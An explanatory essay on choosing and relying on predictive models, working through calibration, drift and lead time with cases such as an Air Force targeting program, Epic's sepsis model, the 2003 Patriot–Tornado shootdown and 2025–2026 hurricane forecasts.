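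Novelty detection compares current inputs with the training data and flags those that are far from anything in it. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar evenings and 10% of familiar ones. If the chance of unfamiliar conditions was 10% before the flag, the flag raises it to about 47%, and the dispatcher should switch to B. In a calm season, when the chance beforehand is 2%, the same flag raises it to only about 14%, and she should stay with A despite the flag.

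A detector also can't react to something it doesn't measure. If A doesn't use voltage and the detector monitors only A's inputs, both will miss a voltage drop. The detector may also flag harmless conditions. For example, a record load on a mild Sunday may be new to the model but well within the range where its equations hold.

A model's stated confidence helps an operator if it matches how often the model is right. But a match across all cases can hide a mismatch in the ones that matter. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 warnings, 900 in familiar conditions and 100 in unfamiliar ones. If 855 of the first group and 45 of the second are correct, the model is right 90% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is right only 45% of the time in unfamiliar conditions.

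Disagreement between models is informative when their errors have different causes. If the two models' errors never exceeded 2.0 and 3.2 points in familiar conditions, their forecasts could differ there by at most 5.2 points, so a gap of 7 points would prove that conditions were unfamiliar. Agreement is weaker evidence because the models may share a mistake.

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time, and drift monitoring tracks a model's inputs, outputs or errors to detect it. If unfamiliar conditions rose from 10% to 40% of cases, A's average error would rise from 2.4 to 3.6. A monthly chart would show the increase, but only after the dispatcher had relied on A for some time. The right answers may also arrive late, or her own switching may hide them.

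### The Air Force's targeting program

A test of an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets shows that a program's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Patrick Tucker's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), a report for the news site Defense One, includes Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that its accuracy on the new data was "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%.

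The 90% was therefore not a measured success rate, and Simpson did not say that any user believed it. An officer who believed it would expect about 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications but get about 75.

The model could not recognise missiles from the new angle, which Simpson blamed on the wrong training data, and its confidence stayed high when its accuracy collapsed. The second fault is arguably worse for an operator, since a reported confidence of 25% would at least have given her a reason to doubt the model. The test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it can't show which change caused the failure.

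A test found the problem, so nobody made a bad choice to rely on the program. Moving it to a new sensor because its confidence was high would have been a mistake. A written condition such as "oblique views only" would have prevented that, and a crew can check it easily because they know where their sensor is pointing. Collecting more data is harder. As Tucker explains, armed forces may have plenty of overhead images and very few from other angles, and foreign missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, which are simplified in their own ways.

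A confidence figure is useful if someone has recently checked it under the same conditions, but the Air Force had changed the conditions. Balis and O'Neill's claim in *Trust in AI* that trust in self-proclaimed confidence is nearly always misplaced seems too strong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system.

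The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Alerts for a random 18% would have missed about 82%.

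Clinicians were already treating many of the patients the model did catch. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts, only 183, or about one in 38, involved sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. That figure is more useful than the AUC for deciding whether to use this model, because it better reflects what the model could add.

Part of the fault lay in the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that its use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed. Clinicians who order antibiotics often suspect an infection, so the model's predictions could be scored as correct for detecting that suspicion. The model also predicted a proxy for sepsis. A member of the 2021 team said, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that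 Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Hospitals also chose poorly if they relied on the developer's accuracy figure without testing the model on their own patients. The Fierce Healthcare article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the team's complaint that confidential performance documents, which no outside expert had reviewed, might not reflect real use.

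A hospital could not have relied on any single figure to predict how well the first version of Epic's sepsis model would perform there. Outside tests produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. A cancer centre could have suspected trouble from that list before running any test. The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models generally had lower and more variable accuracy in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

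Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site and every alert threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
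| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row follows from Epic's documented advice against using scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. A hospital that follows Epic's advice should use no model for those patients and must find them in some other way.

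All four health systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so the study did not measure how well it works untuned. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second. Accuracy alone does not easily explain why so many still used the first, but a hospital that switches has to train and test the new model first.

The researchers' definition of sepsis may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. They counted a case only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to do both, it could help make the patient count as a case, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived.

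A silent test avoids the problem by running the model on live patients without showing clinicians its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of the second version, covering 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. They also note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, although a busy nurse might easily read it that way.

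Their breakdown by type of patient shows that, under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis, so much of the model's overall score came from ranking them below sicker people. A doctor on a ward already knows that her patients were ill enough to admit, so 0.75 is the better guide for her.

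The first version also provides a case of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a week shortly before each hospital group's first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

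The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false or may have reflected a real increase in severe illness. Counting alerts can quickly show that something has changed, but it can't identify the cause. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. This was a decision about whether to rely on the model, and the hospital could make it before knowing whether the model was still accurate. Even correct alerts could have been unsuitable, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and these patients had a virus. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version week by week in 2024 and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and included no comparable disruption.

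### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Horowitz and Kahn cite this accident, among others involving the Patriot, as an example of automation bias. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the battery's operators still had to decide whether to act on its output in this situation, as users of any model do.

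The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, explains how the error arose. The rules were based on an object's flight profile and whether it replied to an electronic request to identify itself as friendly. They were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

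Broad rules make more sense where enemy missiles are common and friendly aircraft are rare. For example, a hypothetical set of rules might catch every enemy missile but mislabel one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. If ten friendly flights pass for every missile, about 1% of the missile labels are wrong. If 10,000 pass for every missile, there are ten false labels for each true one. A crew should trust a missile label far less in the second case, even though the rules are the same.

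The Tornado's failure to reply was also weaker evidence of an enemy than the rules implied, because a missing reply is strong evidence only if friendly aircraft can be expected to reply. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for the kind of identification request that all coalition aircraft used, and could send only one other kind.

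Other failures concerned the crew's reliance on the system. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have given them independent evidence against the label.

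The crew had about a minute to decide. Waiting would have served as a check, because the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting also carried a risk, since a real missile would have kept coming. Under the selection rule, the crew would have to weigh that risk against the chance that the label was wrong, but they had neither the information nor the training to estimate that chance.

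Putting most of the blame on the crew would be unfair. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent such a mistake. The people who wrote the rules and the training had largely decided in advance how far a crew would rely on the classification. Tighter criteria would have corrected the model, and better communications and practice with false alarms would have helped a crew notice when it was wrong.

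### When people use a capable system too little

An operator can also lose by rejecting a model that fits. Balis and O'Neill give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than their controllers allowed. NASA feared the consequences of a failure, so it relied on large teams of engineers to manage the rovers in detail. Balis and O'Neill take the case from Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013). That paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, calls this under-reliance. Under-reliance is a kind of disuse in which human practice or policy holds back a competent machine.

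Competence alone doesn't show that NASA was wrong. Under the selection rule, the size of a loss matters as well as its probability, and nobody could repair or replace a rover on Mars. Suppose letting a rover choose its own route saves one day of work, and the rover has 1,000 useful days left. The risk is worth taking if the chance of losing the rover on that drive is below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the engineers are right to keep control. Bradshaw and colleagues give no such probabilities, so their account shows that NASA was cautious but not that it was too cautious.

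Fear of failure may not have been the only reason for the apparent under-use of autonomy. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that autonomy slowed earlier rovers down, whereas Perseverance can process images while it drives. If so, some of the under-use was a sensible response to a slow system. But *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that most planetary missions rarely use or even consider autonomous capabilities because of institutional barriers. It traces the concern to a 1980 report to NASA by Carl Sagan and others, which identified culture as a main obstacle.

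Under-use is harder to discover than overuse. The loss of the Tornado led to official investigations in two countries, but nobody investigates when a rover covers less ground than it could have. Under-use also prevents people from gathering the evidence that could end it, because a rover that never drives itself builds up no record of safe drives. Short drives over easy ground would provide some evidence at little risk. A control room can learn about a neglected model at even less risk by running it silently beside the one in use and recording which performs better in calm weather and in storms.

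## How does the time horizon change which model to rely on?

A model that suits today's conditions can still be wrong for a decision that reaches further ahead, because errors grow with lead time, and faster in some models than in others. Long forecasts also take longer to prove right or wrong, so an operator who trusts a model too much takes longer to find out. Urgent decisions, however, leave little time to check the advice. A dispatcher deciding about the next ten minutes usually has accurate predictions and soon learns the result, but she can hardly check anything, whereas she has time to check predictions for next week.

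### The five-hour crossover

In another made-up example, two models forecast the load on a power line h hours ahead, as a percentage of its limit. Model A extends the latest readings, and its average error is 1 + 0.5h percentage points. Model B uses the weather forecast and typical demand, and its average error is 3 + 0.1h percentage points. A starts out more accurate, but its error grows five times as fast. Their errors are equal when 1 + 0.5h = 3 + 0.1h, which gives h = 5.

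| Hours ahead | Error of A | Error of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | A |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | A |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | B |
| 12 | 7.0 | 4.2 | B |

A dispatcher can't tell from a single average which model is better at each time horizon. Across the hourly forecasts from one to twelve hours ahead, A's average error is 4.25 and B's is 3.65. If she saw only those averages, she would choose B for every forecast, including the one for the next hour, where B's error is twice A's. Using A for forecasts up to five hours ahead and B after that would lower the average error to 3.3.

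The lead time that matters depends on how early she has to act. If a reserve power station takes eight hours to start, she needs an eight-hour forecast and should use B. If another station can start within an hour, she can wait seven hours and then use A, whose error will be 1.5 instead of the 3.8 for B's eight-hour forecast. The wait may be worthwhile if the faster station doesn't cost much more to run. For a decision that covers a span of time, such as taking a line out of service for maintenance from three to eight hours from now, she can compare average errors. A's is 3.75 and B's is 3.55, so B is slightly better overall, although A is better at the start.

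Delays in producing a forecast also move the crossover. Suppose B's forecasts reach the dispatcher two hours after the data they start from. A forecast for h hours from now is then made from data h + 2 hours older than the time it predicts, so B's error is 3 + 0.1(h + 2), and the crossover moves from 5 hours to 5.5. The same delay in A would move it to 2.5 hours, because a delay adds more error to a model whose error grows quickly.

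### How weather forecasting methods differ by lead time

The simplest weather forecast is persistence, which assumes that present conditions, or a storm's present motion, will continue. It takes almost no computation and is hard to improve on for the next few minutes. Radar nowcasting projects the rain already on the radar forward along its recent path. It is most useful for the next hour or two, because it can't predict a storm that hasn't formed yet. Physics-based models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere's motion, so they can predict new developments days ahead, but they need powerful computers and take time to run.

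Learned models find patterns in past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), told Michigan Public (2025) that they detect relationships too subtle for a person to extract. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), a report by a Florida television station, describes them as much faster than physics-based models. It also says they correct their mistakes "on-the-fly", but a forecaster should treat that claim with caution because a trained network normally stays the same until its developers retrain it.

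Speed matters because a late forecast is out of date. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* how the NHC handles models that finish too late. Its forecasters start work on a forecast at 12:00 UTC and publish it at 15:00, but the main US global model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. They use the 06:00 run instead, shifting it so that its predicted 12:00 position matches the storm's actual position. The model's contribution to a 12-hour forecast is therefore an adjusted 18-hour forecast. Faster AI models could shorten this delay, but some didn't arrive reliably on time in 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in live operations.

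### The 2025 hurricane season

The NHC scores its own forecasts and the models at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual position. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each):

| | 12 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology and persistence | 41.0 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
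| US global model | 26.8 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Canadian global model | 28.0 | 91.7 | 126.1 | 150.4 | 179.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 19.6 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official NHC forecast | 20.4 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

The baseline in the top row combines a storm's present motion with the typical behaviour of past storms and uses no information about the current atmosphere. Forecasters measure skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error. Over the full 2025 season, the official forecast's error was about eight times as large at 120 hours as at 12, but its skill was higher (63% against 52%) because the baseline's error grew even more. A growing error is therefore a poor reason to abandon a model if every alternative is getting worse faster.

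The US and Canadian models are both physics-based, but their ranking in the Atlantic changed with lead time. The US model was more accurate up to 60 hours ahead, and the Canadian model was more accurate from 72 hours. By 120 hours, the US model's error was twice the Canadian model's. In the eastern Pacific, however, the US model was more accurate at every lead time, so a forecaster who switched to the Canadian model at 72 hours because of the Atlantic results would have chosen the worse model.

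Google DeepMind's entry, the average of a set of forecasts from a learned model, also performed differently in the two regions. In the Atlantic, its error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at 72 hours and 2% smaller at 96, but 3% larger at 120. In the eastern Pacific, it was slightly worse than the official forecast at 12 and 24 hours, better from 36 hours, and 22% better at 120.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's preliminary 2026 results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model again had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. A forecaster who concluded from the 2025 Atlantic season that the model loses its advantage by day five would probably have relied on it too little in 2026.

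The long-range figures are uncertain because they come from few storms. The Atlantic comparison at 120 hours includes 59 forecasts, but many were made six hours apart for the same storm, so they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests. The NHC also counts a forecast only if the storm still exists at the time it predicts, so the five-day results come entirely from long-lived storms. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast is also not completely independent of the AI models, since the NHC's forecasters had begun using them.

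The ranking changes again for intensity, a storm's maximum wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's model had a smaller average error than HFAI, a regional hurricane model, at 12 hours (6.3 knots against 7.0) but a larger one at 120 hours (16.7 knots against 12.0). In the preliminary 2026 results, DeepMind's model is about as accurate as the official intensity forecast, and both are less accurate than HCCA, which combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their known biases. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast may therefore need one model for the storm's path and another for its intensity.

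The NHC also uses past errors to show how much margin a forecast needs. It draws a circle around each predicted position on its maps, sized to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 95 at 72 hours and 200 at 120 hours. A port 150 nautical miles from the predicted position is outside the circle at three days but inside it at five. The storm could still hit the port at three days, because a third of past errors were larger than the radius and the circle covers only the storm's centre, not its full width.

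### Do learned models miss extremes?

A learned model may underestimate a record-breaking storm because its training data contain no storm that strong. Physics-based models use physical laws that still hold for such a storm, but they also contain approximations that may fail.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both a leading physics-based global model and a learned one. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the learned model predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 better than the physics-based one but had basically no skill at predicting intensity. Local 10 later reported that the learned model greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third when developers tested it on the 2025 season. This is encouraging, but the correction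 still has to work on new storms, and it doesn't yet apply to the sets of forecasts that professional forecasters prefer.

Learning from history can't fully explain the failure. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the European physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity. In the Atlantic, its average error at 48 hours was 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the simple baseline. DeepMind's model, also a learned model, had an error of 12.3 knots, slightly better than the official forecast's 13.1.

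Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, reached Category 5, the highest on the scale. According to slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. But a storm with extreme winds may follow an ordinary path, and the NHC's track errors tend to be smaller for stronger storms. A good track forecast for Melissa is therefore weak evidence about how a learned model handles extremes.

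Rapid intensification is a more demanding test. The NHC defines it as a rise in maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025 and accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts there. Over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, the NHC's forecasters detected more of these episodes than the models they used did. DeepMind's hurricane model appeared only in June 2025, so the three-year comparison provides little evidence about it.

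Learned models can therefore miss dangerous winds, but the hurricane results don't show that all of them do, and those results don't separate out record-breaking events. To rely on a learned model in an extreme storm, a forecaster needs to know how large its errors are at each lead time for strong and rapidly strengthening storms.

### Why forecasters may prefer a less accurate forecast

Forecasters judge models by their steadiness as well as their accuracy. An evacuation takes days to organise and is costly to reverse, so they don't want the predicted track to swing back and forth every six hours. Cangialosi and colleagues measure how much the forecast for around four and five days ahead changes from one update to the next. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast was about as accurate as TVCA, one of the methods that combine models, but steadier.

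In an invented example, a storm will pass 10 miles west of a port. Four successive forecasts from a jumpy model place it 30 miles west, 20 miles east, 30 miles west and 10 miles west, with an average error of 17.5 miles. A steadier source gives 50, 40, 30 and 20 miles west, with an average error of 25. The jumpy model is more accurate, but a harbour master who moves ships according to which side the storm will pass would change the plan twice with the jumpy model and never with the steadier source.

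Hurricane Lowell, which passed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, was a real case of this kind. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast but jumped around before settling on the eastward shift that brought the storm close to Kauai. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner and with more consistent timing. His judgement concerns one storm, and he used to work for the NHC, but it shows that an experienced forecaster can have good reasons to prefer the source with the larger average error.

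A forecaster who keeps the forecast steady until a change is confirmed will warn people later if the storm really has changed course. Smoothing the forecast also hides jumps between model runs, which can indicate an uncertain track. It seems sensible to plan from the steadier forecast while watching the raw models for signs that the plan may need to change.

### When results arrive late

An operator learns whether to trust a model partly by comparing its predictions with what happens, and a longer lead time slows this down. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours. It can score a 12-hour prediction after issuing two more forecasts, but it issues 20 more before it can score a five-day prediction. If the model has developed a fault, all 20 may be affected.

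Slow feedback also makes it harder to tell which decision caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysing how 26 people played a naval game. Each player divided five aircraft between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on defence, and another recommended how many to send on attack. Players made a decision every minute, had 30 seconds to make it, and received a final score after at most seven minutes. Each person played six games that counted.

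Sending defenders late and gradually tended to produce the best scores, while the timing of attacks mattered less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. They had probably concluded that they should keep more aircraft in reserve, but attacking later was a less useful correction than changing their defence. Some players did change their defence after a loss.

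Parakh and Feigh attribute the pattern to delayed feedback and the presence of two advisers. The experiment can't confirm either cause, because every player had two advisers and a delayed final score, with no comparison group that had immediate feedback or a single adviser. Feedback wasn't entirely delayed either, since players could watch both sides' running scores during the game. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that they identified the best strategy from observed scores, without proving it was optimal. The results show what players changed but not which adviser they blamed, because Parakh and Feigh collected ratings of trust in each adviser but didn't analyse them.

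A dispatcher could make a similar mistake. Suppose one model forecasts tomorrow's demand, another recommends which power stations to start, and the region runs short of power. If she blames the forecast when the recommendation was at fault, she may replace the wrong model. The control room could avoid this by recording each model's output and scoring it separately, for example by comparing forecast demand with actual demand before judging the choice of stations.

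*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied how people's reliance on a tool develops over several days of real work. The tool recommended working hours to drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash and estimated their earnings. Chen and colleagues assigned 51 drivers to four versions, all of which showed estimates for individual hours. The first version also showed an average estimate for the week, the second an average for each day, and the third a range from a bad week to a good one. The fourth showed the same range with more cautious wording, describing what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

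| Version | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust during use (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The figures are estimates from statistical models. Chen and colleagues expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Instead, ranges raised trust significantly compared with the weekly estimate before drivers used the tool, though this difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Drivers relied significantly more on daily estimates and cautiously worded ranges than on the weekly estimate, although they didn't trust those versions more. They also relied more on the estimates when they felt they had earned at least the estimated amount.

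Daily estimates may have helped because drivers could compare them with their earnings each evening, whereas they had to wait a week to check a weekly figure. The study doesn't establish this, since every version also gave hourly figures that drivers could check even sooner. Its measure of reliance is also imperfect. It counted drivers as not relying on the tool if they planned to use it less the next day or didn't complete the next day's survey. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished all seven days, and some may have skipped a survey for reasons unrelated to the tool.

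In interviews, some drivers described the hourly estimates as erratic but the daily totals as accurate. This would be expected if overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over the day. If the error in each hour's estimate is typically $8 and the errors are independent, the error in a four-hour total is typically $16, or only $4 an hour. A prediction for a longer period can therefore be easier to get right than one for a single hour within it. A dispatcher may have good reason to trust a model's estimate of tomorrow's total demand but not its estimate for 6 p.m.

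One practitioner's account suggests that AI is most useful where feedback is fast. He leads development at a company whose software plans the work of airline crews, and was one of 18 senior practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026). He found AI most valuable in real-time recovery, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Bosch and colleagues use his account to illustrate what they call operational trust, which people build by measuring a system's results in use.

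This is one person's view, reported in the researchers' words. Feedback may also not be the main reason for the difference. When a storm grounds dozens of flights, planners need new crew schedules immediately, and people may not be able to produce them in time. With a month to plan, people and older software can do more of the work. So AI could be more valuable in a crisis even if its users learned nothing about its accuracy until weeks later.

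Feedback on military decisions is slow and unclear, especially for commanders higher up the chain, according to *Trust in AI*. A platoon commander may learn within the hour whether software correctly located a vehicle, while a headquarters that chose its axis of advance on a model's advice may wait weeks to learn whether the advice was good.

A headquarters could catch some of the model's faults early by scoring its short-range predictions, such as where enemy units will be tomorrow. But good short-range predictions don't guarantee good long-range ones. In the Atlantic in 2025, the US global model was more accurate than the Canadian one at two days, but its error was twice the Canadian model's at five days. Anyone who chose between them on two-day results would have picked the wrong model for a five-day decision.

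### When there is no time to check

The time an operator has to check a warning is the warning time minus the time the model takes to run and the time she needs to act. If a model warns of an overload ten minutes ahead, takes one minute to run, and the switching takes three, the dispatcher has six minutes to check. If the warning comes five minutes ahead, she has one. A simulation that takes four minutes would help her in the first case but not the second.

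Advice given earlier is usually less accurate, but it can still lead to better decisions if the decision-maker has time to check it. Suppose a model's advice is right 95% of the time one hour ahead, when it is too late to check, and 85% of the time three hours ahead. If the extra two hours allow a check that corrects 80% of the wrong advice and never overturns good advice, the earlier advice leads to 97 correct decisions in 100. If the check corrects only half the wrong advice, the earlier advice leads to 92.5 correct decisions in 100, and waiting is better.

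In some jobs, no amount of planning leaves enough time to check an AI's advice fully. Balis and O'Neill note in *Trust in AI* that the need for fast reactions in battle may limit such checks. They also expect competition to make this worse, since one side's use of AI to decide faster pressures the other to do the same. A commander may then have less time to check because of the enemy's choice of technology, even if her own model and the quality of its advice haven't changed.

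Balis and O'Neill's clearest example is missile defence. Most such systems can detect and destroy an incoming missile without human intervention, because even experienced operators typically can't respond fast enough. Balis and O'Neill argue that the risk of responding late usually exceeds the risk of an occasional accident, and note that these systems work within narrow limits and after rigorous testing. When people can't check a system's advice in the moment, they have to check it beforehand, in conditions like those the system will face. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado used criteria too broad for the threat it faced.

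### The length of task an AI agent can complete

METR, which evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" in another sense, to mean the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person four hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the agent takes or how far ahead it can predict, so a dispatcher can't infer from it that the agent will accurately forecast demand four hours ahead.

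In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result is a lower limit and a poor basis for ranking the strongest models. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, because agents fail more often on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

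The 80% horizon is more relevant to an operator who delegates work, because she has to find and repair the failures. Suppose a switching study would take her two hours, and checking an agent's version takes 75 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time, and she redoes the study whenever it fails, she spends an average of 2 hours 15 minutes, which is 15 minutes more than doing the study herself. If it succeeds 80% of the time, she spends an average of 1 hour 39 minutes and saves 21 minutes. This assumes her check catches every failure. If she can't check the work at all, one wrong study in five is probably too many for a decision about a live grid.

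## Who should choose the model: the operator, the software or the organisation?

An operator who chose a model for each decision would need to know each model's record, its validity range and the current conditions, often within minutes. Software could choose for her, or her organisation could decide in advance which models staff may use for which purposes.

| | Operator chooses | Software chooses | Organisation chooses |
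|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to minutes each time | Almost instant | Weeks or months, but before the shift starts |
| Knowledge of the situation | Includes things no sensor records | Only what the software measures | Typical conditions, not tonight's |
| Operator's workload | Highest | Low, unless it sends many alerts | Low |
| Accountability | Clear who chose, though she may have lacked the means to choose well | Hard to assign | Named people sign the approval |

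A control room can combine the three. It might approve two forecasting models, let software switch between them every five minutes and let the dispatcher overrule the software. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes similar mixtures in transport. Railway operators are exploring software that reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities, as well as systems in which dispatchers and an AI check each other's proposals. One option for air traffic control is "management by consent", in which the AI acts only after a person approves.

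### What the operator needs in order to choose

A dispatcher may know from a phone call that a substation is flooding when this is not in either model's data. To use that knowledge in choosing a model, she needs a display that shows whether conditions are within each model's validity range and how each model has performed in such conditions at the relevant lead time. She also needs to know the latest time at which she can decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. Mussi and colleagues call this the last time to decide.

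One tool already in use leaves the choice with the operator, but she chooses between plans rather than models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which is used in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It suggests several ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours and lists the pros and cons of each. The idea is that an operator has to think about the plans to compare them, whereas she may just accept or reject a single recommendation. But GridOptions still lacks measures of its own uncertainty and reliability, so she can see that one plan needs fewer switching steps than another without knowing how far to trust the forecast behind either.

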